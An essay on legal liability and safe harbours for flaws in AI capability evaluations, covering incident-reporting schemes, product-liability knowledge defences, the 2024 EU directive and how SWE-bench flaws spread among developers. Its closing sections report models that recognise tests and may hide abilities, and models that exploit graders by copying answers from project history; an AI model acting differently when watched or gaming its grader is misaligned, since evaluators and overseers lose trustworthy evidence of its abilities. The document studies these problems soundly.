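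By the time of a 2019 HHS OIG review, more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But between 2010 and 2022, only 3 to 13 of these organisations a year sent data to the national database meant to combine their reports. The review found that 31 of 74 organisations couldn't contribute because they didn't use the required format. Some hospitals also had to describe the same event differently for different bodies. One organisation said the data its hospitals sent to Medicare about patients' falls were nearly useless to it, because Medicare collects them to adjust payments, not to learn how to prevent falls.

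Even with legal protection, people can't report harm they haven't noticed, and hospitals' own systems missed 49% of the harm that the inspectors identified. Hospitals were also unsure what the protection covered, which made some reluctant to share data. An AI scheme with vague limits would probably have the same problem, because the lawyers who decide whether to send a report have to consider when the protection might not apply.

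The evidence does not show that compulsory reporting works better. HHS OIG also found that hospitals reported significantly fewer events than Medicare's administrators and the states expected them to. Neither promising confidentiality nor requiring reports has given the American government a good count of injured patients.

### Confidentiality and other developers' repairs

A confidential report can also leave other developers exposed to the same flaw. If a developer tells a reporting body that the grader in a shared cyber test is broken, and the body keeps the report private, other developers will continue to rely on their scores. Hospitals can often learn from patterns across many reports, but a single report of a broken grader is enough to warn other developers, so delay has no benefit.

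The protection should therefore cover which company found the flaw and what the flaw revealed about its models, but not which test is broken or how to repair it. In the hospital programme, a contractor removes identifying details before anyone analyses the national data. That will work less well for AI, because there are so few leading developers that an expert might guess which one reported the flaw. A developer that reports should expect its competitors to work out who it is, and the law should prevent the report from being used against it in court even after they do.

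### Researchers outside the companies

These protections do little for an academic who finds a flaw in somebody else's test. The hospital has no reason to sue her, but a developer may close her account, accuse her of breaking its terms of use or refuse to work with her again. The rule against punishing hospital staff who report in good faith fits her situation better than Rule 407.

An AI version could bar a developer from suing a researcher or revoking her access if she tests a model in good faith, avoids other people's data and gives the developer a short time to respond before she publishes. It should leave her liable for real damage, since an AI agent in a badly isolated test can target strangers on the internet. It wouldn't give her the training data or stored answers that she might need to prove contamination. But unlike the protections for developers, it takes nothing away from injured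 people. Her paper is public, and the hospital's lawyers can use it against any developer that ignored it.

### Certification or supervision

Two American proposals would change developers' incentives more radically. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would reduce their liability, while Ramakrishnan's proposal would give somebody the power to make sure they investigate. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued together in 2025 that reducing uncertainty about the risks of frontier AI was one of the main tasks of regulation.

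Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm others cause by misusing its models, but not from claims over its own internal use of a model or from statutes such as consumer protection laws. It would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke the standards and the private body withdrew the immunity.

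Ball would bar claims like the hospital's. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally don't pay for their customers' crimes. He points out that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, while a federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. On those figures, getting $10 million to the hospital would cost about $20 million through the courts and less than $12 million through a scheme like the one for vaccines. But Ball's proposal doesn't create a compensation fund, so the hospital would get nothing from a merely careless developer. He does suggest limiting the immunity to smaller harms, for example property damage below $500 million, which would just exclude the $500 million attack imagined earlier.

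Ball's proposal has no specific rule for a flaw that a rival publishes. A private body could require its members to check every credible report about a test they use, and a good one presumably would. If it didn't, a developer could keep using the test until the next annual audit. Because the immunity has an exception for recklessness, a developer that read the rival's paper, confirmed the flaw and did nothing might well lose its immunity, while one that never read the paper might be only negligent and keep it. The proposal would then protect developers that don't know about a flaw better than those that do, when a safe harbour for finders should do the opposite.

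Another safeguard might also discourage developers from publishing flaws. If a private body ignored its members' failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose its immunity. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, but it would give a developer some reason to keep quiet about a serious fault it found in its own certifier's preferred test.

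In another essay, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considers a simpler bargain in which following industry best practice protects a developer from liability. This would deal with published flaws less well unless somebody updated the list of best practices quickly, because a developer could keep its immunity by running a test that everyone knew was broken.

Ramakrishnan proposes instead that the law require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and empower officials or independent private experts to check that they do so competently before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought prescriptive regulation might be premature, but he has since changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are emerging. When one developer published a flaw in a test, these supervisors could ask every other developer whether it had used the test and what it had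 done about the flaw.

A developer under supervision needs less protection for its findings, since it can no longer avoid bad news by not looking. It would probably also get less protection. Under the reasoning in the Bali case, a report that the law obliges a company to help with isn't a voluntary measure, so an injured person could use it in court. That would help injured people get compensation, but developers might be less frank with a supervisor whose files a jury could see.

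Ramakrishnan also lists ways legislatures could change liability itself, although he doubts that they would be enough. One would impose extra damages on a developer that injured somebody and hadn't found and disclosed the harm, or taken reasonable steps to do so. This would make staying silent more expensive, and it wouldn't hide anything from victims. Another would apply after a catastrophe. If the developer had failed to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer was using, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe, the developer could owe extra damages or penalties and its directors could be personally liable.

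If a rival had replaced the faulty grader, this last change would put heavy pressure on other developers to do the same. A paper that no developer had acted on would create no such pressure. Because the trigger is a rival's use of the precaution, even if undisclosed, a fair version would have to cover only precautions that the rival had made public.

### Finding a flaw and failing to repair it

The reasons for protecting a finder do not justify excusing a developer that finds a flaw and does nothing about it. Suppose the developer released its model in January, discovered the broken grader on 1 March and reported it that week. The hospital's lawyer might use the report to argue that the release was careless. The law can reasonably forbid that use, because it would make the developer worse off for having looked. But if the model is still running without safeguards when the criminal strikes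 in September, the lawyer should be able to use the same report to show that the developer had known of the danger for six months.

Judges already make distinctions like this under Rule 407, which excludes evidence for one purpose and admits it for another. But jurors may find it hard to ignore part of a document, even when the judge firmly instructs them to. A fixed period is easier to apply. The law might keep the report out of court in any case about an injury within 60 days of the finding, and admit it as evidence of what the developer knew if the injury came later. A time limit also ends the protection when it is no longer justified, because the developer has had two months to act. The period should be much shorter for a fault that takes minutes to repair.

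If the duty to retest begins when a developer learns of a flaw, the developer that finds it has to start retesting before anyone else, and a company that would rather not retest has a reason not to look for flaws. The law could instead start the retesting period for every developer, including the finder, on the day the flaw is published, provided the finder publishes within 14 days of confirming it.

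On the invented figures, a two-week delay in the finder's own retest costs the public about $61,000 if the risk is spread evenly over a year. Publication brings $4.8 million in net gains from the other four developers' retests, so the allowance would pay for itself if it made publication even two percentage points more likely. The finder should still take easy precautions at once, such as restricting cyber use, because it is the only developer that knows about the danger so far.

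## When the law treats a published flaw as known

Once one developer has published a flaw, the legal position of the others depends partly on what the law treats them as knowing. Manufacturers have litigated that question for decades, usually by pleading the state-of-the-art defence. Most of the cases concern product liability, but they are also relevant to negligence, because American judges have defined knowledge in much the same way in both.

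### Three meanings of "state of the art"

A manufacturer that pleads the state of the art may be arguing that it did what the rest of its industry did (custom), that nobody could yet have made the product safer (technical feasibility), or that nobody could yet have known about the danger.

The developer that released its model after the faulty cyber test credited it with 18 of 40 tasks would make three arguments: its competitors ran the same 40 tasks (custom), nobody had a better test or a classifier that worked (feasibility), and nobody could have found out that the model was able to break into the hospital's network (knowledge). If the fault is a grader that accepts only lower-case flags, the custom argument may be true, but the feasibility and knowledge arguments are very weak, because anyone could have checked the rejected answers by hand.

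The choice of meaning can decide a case. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that in New Jersey a manufacturer has an absolute defence to a claim about its design if it complied with the technological state of the art at the time of sale, but not to a claim that it failed to warn. The state's statute also protects a manufacturer that gives an adequate warning about a danger it "discovers or reasonably should discover" after the product has left its control. So if a court there treated a model as a product, the developer couldn't ignore a danger that became known after release.

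### Asbestos and an expert's knowledge

The leading American statement of what a manufacturer should know comes from an asbestos case. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, disabled him. He also developed a cancer called mesothelioma and died before the trial. The Fifth Circuit, in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), upheld a jury's verdict against six manufacturers that had never warned him. (The Fifth Circuit is a federal appeals court, and it was applying Texas law.)

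By the mid-1930s doctors universally accepted that asbestos dust was a hazard, and they had reported cases among insulation workers by 1934. But in the first large survey of those workers, in 1945, researchers found only three cases of asbestosis among men in east coast navy shipyards and called the work "relatively safe". Yet 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose the disease until ten to twenty-five years or more after exposure begins. In a study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union, published in 1965, other researchers found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and abnormalities in more than 90% of those with over forty years' experience.

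The 1945 survey resembles a capability evaluation that gives a clean result because of how the evaluators ran it. An expert could have seen the problem before the 1965 study by comparing the men's years of service with the time the disease takes to appear. The survey itself cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases.

The judges mentioned the survey's weakness but didn't base their decision on it. They held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries, and courts will presume that it knows about them. It must also test its own product, with an effort that matches the danger, and may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None of the manufacturers had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

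On this reasoning, a developer should have known about a flaw by the time it was published, and possibly earlier. If a competent evaluator would have found the grader's fault by reading a few of the rejected answers, the developer can't use the lack of published criticism as an excuse. This is stricter than the English date-of-knowledge cases, which start from what an ordinary employer should have learned from others.

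However, the Fifth Circuit required warnings only about dangers that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which it said matched the standard of care in negligence. A lawyer with a single paper about a benchmark has much less evidence than Borel's lawyers, who could cite decades of medical literature about the dust itself.

### A defence refused and restored

New Jersey's highest court went further in 1982 in another asbestos case, Beshada v. Johns-Manville, when it refused to let the manufacturers argue that science could not have discovered the danger when they sold their products. It reasoned that blame is irrelevant in strict liability, so a court should treat manufacturers as if they knew of the danger, whatever scientists knew at the time, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983). If that rule applied to AI models, it would not matter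 when a flaw was published, because the developer would be liable for failing to warn even of a danger that nobody could have found.

The court retreated about two years later in *Feldman*, where the plaintiff blamed an antibiotic for discoloured teeth. *Feldman v Lederle* records the maker's reply that nobody knew of this side effect when it distributed its warnings. The court limited a drug maker's duty to dangers that the maker knew about, or should have known about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge", in the words of the Supreme Court of New Jersey in a later appeal of the same dispute. It also confined *Beshada* to its facts, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs* (1984).

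The retreat was only partial. CaseMine's *Applicability of Strict Product Liability to Prescription Drugs* reports that *Feldman* made the manufacturer prove its lack of knowledge, because it understands the risks of its product better than the patient does. The same rule would help the injured person a good deal in a case about an evaluation, since most of the evidence about what a developer read and tested is in its own files. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos makers still couldn't use the defence against strict liability claims in that state, and that singling them out didn't violate their right to equal protection.

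California reached a result like *Feldman*'s in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), in which a naval shipyard electrician sued over asbestos. The state's appeal courts had disagreed about whether a manufacturer could offer evidence of the state of the art. The California Supreme Court allowed it, reasoning that such evidence is relevant if a claim for failure to warn depends on what the manufacturer knew or could have known, according to Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Owens Corning Fiberglass Corp*.

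The knowledge-based rule now generally governs American claims about warnings. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that most states have adopted strict product liability as set out in the American Law Institute's second Restatement, a summary of the law from the 1960s. The official comment that the Fifth Circuit applied in *Borel* limits the duty to warn to dangers the seller knows or should know about. The third Restatement, of 1998, puts more weight on negligence and defines a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the *foreseeable* risks, but it has not been widely accepted. An American developer that could not have known about a danger can therefore usually defend against a claim that it should have warned people, and *Borel* sets the standard for how hard it must have looked.

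### Research from Manchuria

European law holds producers strictly liable, with a narrow exception for lack of knowledge. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the exception to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. A 1976 proposal would have made producers pay even for defects that science could not have detected. Governments disagreed, and the Product Liability Directive of 1985 was a compromise that included the development risks defence but let each country remove it.

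Britain enacted the defence in its own words, which let a producer escape liability if a producer of similar goods could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a court could consider what a careful company in the industry would have done. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because no British court had yet misread the Act, and the Act required judges to interpret it in line with the Directive.

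The Commission lost the case but got most of the standard it wanted. The court held that the test is objective, so a producer has to prove that even the most advanced science and engineering of the time wasn't enough to reveal the defect. Neither industry practice nor what that particular producer knew settles the matter. The knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the producer put the product into circulation, and the court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means.

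Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, had already suggested an answer. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reprints a later English judgment that quotes him. He compared an American university study published in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian research. In his view, a court should consider everything in circulation among scientists, but also the "actual opportunities for the information to circulate".

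Tesauro gave much less weight to scientific disagreement. He thought that if a single isolated opinion held that a product might be dangerous, the risk was no longer unforeseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. A developer that waits for other researchers to replicate a finding may therefore act reasonably under negligence law and still lose the European defence. But his rule is harder to apply to evaluation flaws, because he was writing about opinions on the product, and a paper showing that a grader rejects correct flags is an opinion about a test.

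Manchuria is no longer a good example of an inaccessible place. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, argues that a producer can't realistically claim a Chinese journal was inaccessible when anyone can find it in seconds and put it through an online translator. Izquierdo Grau makes the same point about translation software. The Mondaq article identifies volume as the main problem. A search on measles and encephalitis would have returned a few hundred papers in 2000 and would now return tens of thousands, many of them without rigorous peer review. The European standard doesn't clearly excuse a producer that missed the relevant paper among so many others.

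Burton J, the judge who quoted Tesauro, suggested unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory as a more useful modern equivalent. Other developers can't find that research with a search engine.

### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and names software as a product. A correction published in May 2026 slightly changed its starting date, and it now covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still applies to anything placed on the market before 9 December.

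The new text keeps the development risks defence but extends the period it covers. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that objective scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered" when the product first reached the market or went into use, "or during the period in which" the manufacturer still controlled it. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else.

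Suppose again that a developer releases a model in March, researchers publish a better way of testing for cyber ability in June, and a criminal uses the model in September. Under the 1985 wording, only what was known in March counted, but under the new wording a developer that still runs the model on its own computers would also have to deal with the June research. Its lawyers might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but then the added phrase would have no effect.

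The position is less certain for developers that have published a model's weights, because they can offer an improved version but can't make anyone install it. Read literally, the definition requires only the ability to supply an update, so a developer might still count as in control of copies it can't make anyone update. The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity, so a company that publishes weights as part of its business can't count on the exemption.

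The Directive also limits the defence that a defect arose only after the sale. A manufacturer can't use that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. But a product isn't defective merely because somebody later sells a better one, so a rival's launch of a model with stronger safeguards would not by itself make the developer's model defective.

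Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, which excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The hospital in the running example therefore could not recover the cost of its locked records, although a patient whose treatment failed because of the attack might have a claim for injury. It is also unclear which AI services count as products. The European Law Institute considers a companion chatbot for consumers clearly a product, but it expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to distinguish supplying software from using software to provide a service.

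The answer may also differ between countries, because the Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. A country that already denies manufacturers the development risks defence may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by that date. Under the old Directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence, according to Burton J's judgment. Izquierdo Grau adds that Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and that France and Germany made exceptions for blood products and pharmaceuticals. If Finland and Luxembourg keep their rules and apply them to software, a developer there could be liable for a danger that no publication had revealed.

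A country can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, which could include AI models. The exclusion must be in the public interest and proportionate to its aim, and the country must wait up to six months while the Commission considers giving an opinion. Writing before the Directive was final, Izquierdo Grau argues that legislators should abolish the defence for products containing AI or that courts should read it very narrowly, because manufacturers could otherwise use unpredictable behaviour as an easy excuse. His proposal goes too far for a danger that nobody could have tested for, but he is right that a developer shouldn't benefit from calling its own model unpredictable.

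### Five places a flaw might appear

The American and European legal tests can give different answers about the same information. In this table, the flaw is the broken grader in the 40-task cyber test, and the developer relied heavily on that test. The answers are predictions based on the cases about other products.

| Where the flaw appears | American rule: should an expert developer have known? | European defence: was the information accessible? |
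|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Yes, soon after publication | Yes, from publication |
| Preprint | Probably, after a short time to check it | Yes, even if nobody else agrees yet |
| Forum post | Only if experts read the forum and the post contains evidence | Probably, if the post is public and easy to find |
| Footnote in a rival's model report | Probably, if it identifies the test | Yes, if the report is public |
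| Private warning | Yes for the recipient, no for others | Yes for the recipient, no for others |

The publication date of a peer-reviewed paper will seldom matter much, because AI researchers usually post a preprint (a version put online before peer review) months earlier. A developer could argue that an unreviewed preprint isn't yet scientific knowledge. The Mondaq article gives this argument some support by citing a 2016 survey in which 70% of researchers had tried and failed to reproduce another researcher's experiment. The argument is fairly good in an American court, which would consider how an expert should have treated the preprint at the time, but weak in Europe if Tesauro was right that one isolated opinion is enough.

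A forum post's content matters more than its author's standing. If the post quotes the line of code that compares the flags, any evaluator can confirm the fault in minutes, and an expert developer that saw it would have no good reason to wait for a paper. An anonymous remark that the benchmark "seems broken" gives an expert little to act on. A European court would also consider how easily developers could have found the post. A public page that appears in a search for the test's name is close to Tesauro's American journal, while a message in an invitation-only chat group is close to his Manchurian one. Web pages also disappear, so an injured person may struggle to show years later what a search would have found.

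A footnote in a rival's model report, the document a company publishes alongside a new model, is public but easy to overlook. Developers have commercial reasons to read each other's reports closely, so a court could fairly expect an expert to notice a rival's statement that it had excluded nine tasks because the checking program rejected valid flags. If the rival wrote only that it had "excluded some tasks", or stopped using the test without saying so, a reader could not tell what was wrong.

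A private warning gives its recipient actual knowledge, so the American answer is simple. In Europe, a recipient warned by email should not be able to use the defence either, even though it depends on the objective state of knowledge rather than on what a particular producer knew. Burton J denied the defence where a risk "is known or should have been known", and he saw its purpose as protecting producers from unknown risks. The email would probably come to light, because under the new Directive a claimant with a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

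If a company finds a flaw and tells only one partner, other developers can still argue in their defence that they could not have known about it. The warning is as inaccessible to them as unpublished research kept in a laboratory.

### When no better test exists

Even a developer that certainly knew about the flaw may not have known that its model was dangerous. Suppose that one new model in four can carry out serious cyberattacks, and that harmless models always pass the test. If the test misses only 3% of the dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 25% to about 1%. Now a paper shows that the test really misses 75% of them. The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing is then

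(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 1) = 20%.

The pass is now almost worthless as evidence. Without any test, the developer would have put the chance that the model is dangerous at 25%, and the pass lowers it only to 20%. But the paper hasn't identified a dangerous model. Four out of five models that passed are harmless, and nobody can yet say which ones.

To use the European defence, the developer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect in the *model*. A paper about the test defeats the defence only if some better test, available at the relevant time, would have exposed the danger. In the case of the broken grader, a better test was always available, because anyone could have regraded the answers and found that the model had solved 27 tasks. The developer would therefore have had no defence even before the paper appeared. The paper only makes this easier for the injured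 person to show.

The date of publication matters most when the paper contains the better test. If researchers publish a new way of prompting in June, and it brings out an ability that every earlier method missed, the danger first becomes discoverable in June. A developer that still controls the model can claim the defence for an injury in May but not for one in September. Relying on the defence would be unwise even for the May injury. If a criminal caused it by getting the model to attack a hospital, that criminal had evidently discovered the ability before the paper was published.

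The defence produces its worst results when nobody can repair the flaw. If models recognise a test and hide what they can do, and no evaluator has found a way round this, the developer can truthfully say that the danger was undiscoverable. The developer may then be less exposed to liability with a useless test than with a slightly faulty one, which is an odd result for a law meant to protect the public.

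Burton J faced a similar problem in the Queen's Bench Division in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors and blood authorities had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, probably 1% to 3% of it in Britain, but for much of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The authorities argued that the defence should protect a producer that can't find the defect in the particular product.

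Burton J rejected the authorities' reading. He held that once a producer knows some of its products have a defect, it supplies them at its own risk, whether or not it can tell which ones are affected. In case a higher court disagreed, he also found that the infection became discoverable in individual donations on 1 March 1990. On the authorities' reading, they would therefore have had a defence to two years of claims, those for blood supplied before that date.

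An injured person could compare a model that passed the discredited test with one of those bags of blood. On the invented figures, the developer knows that one in five passing models is dangerous and releases its own without knowing whether it is one of them. But the comparison depends on good evidence for the figures. The blood authorities knew that some of the blood they supplied was infected. A developer that has read only that a test is unreliable knows that the test can't rule out the danger, which is weaker knowledge. If researchers had shown that several similar models hid a dangerous ability, the developer's knowledge would be much closer to that of the blood authorities.

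Other courts needn't follow Burton J, because his was a trial court's decision under the old Directive. In 1999 an Amsterdam court had allowed a blood supplier the defence when a donor had caught HIV too recently for any test to detect it. Burton J also dealt with bags of blood that differed from the safe product the authorities meant to supply, whereas every copy of a model is the same. He accepted that such uniform products might raise harder problems. The new Directive gives developers another small argument, because it drops the old reference to discovering "the existence of the defect", which he interpreted as covering a defect known only in general.

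Negligence law handles the hopeless test better, because a court can consider whether the developer should have released the model with so little evidence. On the earlier invented figures for an attack (a 2% chance that safeguards would have stopped one, and a $500 million loss), a 20% chance that the model is dangerous makes those safeguards worth

0.20 × 0.02 × $500 million = $2 million.

A developer can make that calculation without a better test. If restricting cyber use costs less than $2 million, the developer should restrict it until a better test exists. The new Directive still allows such claims, and the European Law Institute adds that they could include claims for breaching the EU's AI Act. The hospital can't use the Directive to claim for its locked records, so it would need a claim of this kind, and it would have to prove that the restriction would have stopped the attack.

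## How fast evaluation findings spread between developers

Lawyers in the noise and asbestos cases could argue over decades of published research. Most findings about AI evaluations are far more recent, and there is little systematic evidence on how they spread. Yet people who favour a duty from the day of publication assume that other developers hear of a flaw quickly, while those who prefer to wait until a finding is accepted assume that somebody will confirm it within a tolerable time. A few well-documented flaws allow a rough check of these assumptions. The sample is small and leans towards famous tests, because flaws that went unnoticed are not documented.

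### A coding benchmark and its replacement

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a real problem that the project's programmers once fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

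On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks, the 27.6% that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault that one of them reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the grading tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a helper function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they checked for extra features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

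That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on its own runs of the test, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. The true share could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI's engineers didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had trained on the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models (its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce parts of the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini needed only the task's identification number to do this in one case. Memorization raises scores and over-strict grading lowers them, so a benchmark with both faults can produce a plausible score that is a poor measure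 of ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less memorisation. The next day, a LessWrong forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged readers not to switch. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, with analysis by Claude, and found many whose tests barely checked the intended feature. In one case the tests required a wrong answer because the benchmark's makers had copied them from a project before its programmers corrected a bug. A commenter later reported auditing the entire set, judging 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and raising this with the benchmark's maintainers without getting a reply.

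In July OpenAI published its own audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by reading the code and running the tests, and a researcher who reviewed their summaries judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and counted 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. OpenAI settled on roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation. This estimate may also be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

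The right conclusion had therefore appeared in the forum post almost five months before the company that recommended the test reached it. A developer that read the post in February could reasonably have wanted more evidence, since one person had audited 100 tasks with a chatbot's help. But the post linked to its full results, and a competent engineer could have checked ten of them in perhaps a day.

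### Who stopped using the tests

OpenAI followed its own advice on SWE-bench Verified. In June, R&D World (2026) published a comparison table that lists scores on both tests for Anthropic's models but "NA" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Verified.

Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem and kept reporting scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a footnote in the Claude Opus 4.7 launch announcement, which says that Anthropic's checks for memorisation flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. OpenAI did something similar when it launched GPT-5.5 in April, adding an asterisk to the Pro score to note evidence of memorisation.

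On 24 July, 151 days after OpenAI's first audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still gave a Verified score of 96.0%. It described the 500 problems as verified solvable by human engineers and didn't mention the audit beside the score. Anthropic left Verified out of the chapter's summary table but kept Pro, with a score of 79.2%. OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of Pro only that month, and a developer can't be expected to rewrite a report of nearly 200 pages in a few days.

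The audit makes the 96.0% score hard to interpret. Opus 5 failed about 20 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing what unstated details a project's programmers would choose, or the reviewers may have been too severe. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, which is a fairly good reason to publish it with a comment.

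Organisations that rank models had less at stake and acted sooner on Pro. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's stored history instead of working it out. The removal came almost sixteen weeks after the forum post, which concerned a different fault.

Others had adopted Pro in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran current models on it, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes validating the set-up by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Matching scores show that the two teams ran the benchmark in the same way, but they can't reveal that its tests reject correct answers, because both teams used the same tests. A court looking for independent confirmation of a flaw or a score should ask whether the second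 team checked the tests themselves or only how the benchmark was run.

Developers also have commercial reasons to be slow. Journalists rank new models by these scores, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did with Pro. In Anthropic's July table, Opus 5 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Pro by 79.2 to 64.6 but loses by 68.8 to 72.7 on DeepSWE, a newer test with tasks written from scratch. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Anthropic published both of its results, so it can't fairly be accused of hiding the worse one. But it kept a test on which it was ahead and OpenAI dropped that test, which may be a coincidence but is something a lawyer would certainly ask about.

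Anthropic corrects tests readily when its own staff find the fault. Before publishing the scores in its Opus 5 report, it dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in one coding benchmark because even the original program didn't reliably pass, and it corrected reference answers in a mathematics benchmark. This suggests that when developers are slow to act on a rival's finding, attention and incentive matter more than the work involved.

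### Coding skill and dangerous abilities

SWE-bench is mainly a test of coding skill. It doesn't measure whether a model can break into a hospital's network or help make a weapon, and a developer that advertises an unreliable coding score might not endanger anyone.

Coding scores can bear on safety decisions. OpenAI says it tracks progress in autonomous coding as part of its Preparedness Framework and that evaluation results inform its safety decisions. A model that writes software well is also better able to automate AI research or find security holes. But Anthropic's report puts the SWE-bench scores in a chapter on general capabilities. Its assessment of catastrophic risk rests on other evidence, and its chapter on cyber risk uses five different tests plus exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A lawyer who wanted to tie a SWE-bench flaw to a decision about safeguards would have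 to show that the score influenced the decision, which looks unlikely in Anthropic's case.

The record shows how long a developer may keep using a test after credible public criticism when little depends on stopping. It is weaker evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Safety staff might react faster to a flaw in a test for weapons knowledge because they have more reason to care. But anyone can download and audit the public SWE-bench tasks, while developers keep many dangerous-capability tests private, with good reason, so outsiders would find fewer of the flaws in those tests and find them later.

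### Models that recognise tests

The evidence that models can tell when they are being tested built up model by model rather than in a single paper, so there is no one publication date from which to measure how fast the finding spread. Anthropic was investigating this ability by the time of its report on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that OpenAI questioned for its February 2026 audit. EvalDetectBench, a 2026 study of twelve models, found the ability in models from several companies.

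Anthropic now measures the problem regularly. In its audit of Opus 5, another AI model ran about 3,200 sessions in which it played the user, invented scenarios and sometimes gave Opus 5 a real computer to work on. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen traits, including how often Opus 5 speculated that it was in a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did so less than earlier models, but said it didn't know why. This is only weak reassurance, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic's researchers therefore also analyse the model's internal workings. By November, the report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had a section on how often the model said it was aware of a grader, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

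Measurement of this flaw has therefore spread within months to at least Anthropic and several outside researchers. A developer can make its tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but nobody can yet certify that a model behaved in a test as it would have in use. A legal deadline for fixing the flaw would therefore be pointless, but a deadline for measuring it and reporting the result would be reasonable, since at least one developer already does so with each major model.

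### Models that exploit the grader

Evaluators have responded faster to models that score well by exploiting the grader, because they can often block a particular shortcut with little work. One example is the copying that led Artificial Analysis to abandon Pro. A software project stores its entire history, including the later human fix for the problem, so a model that searches the history can find the answer. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history from after the problem and cuts off network access. A developer using Pro could do the same.

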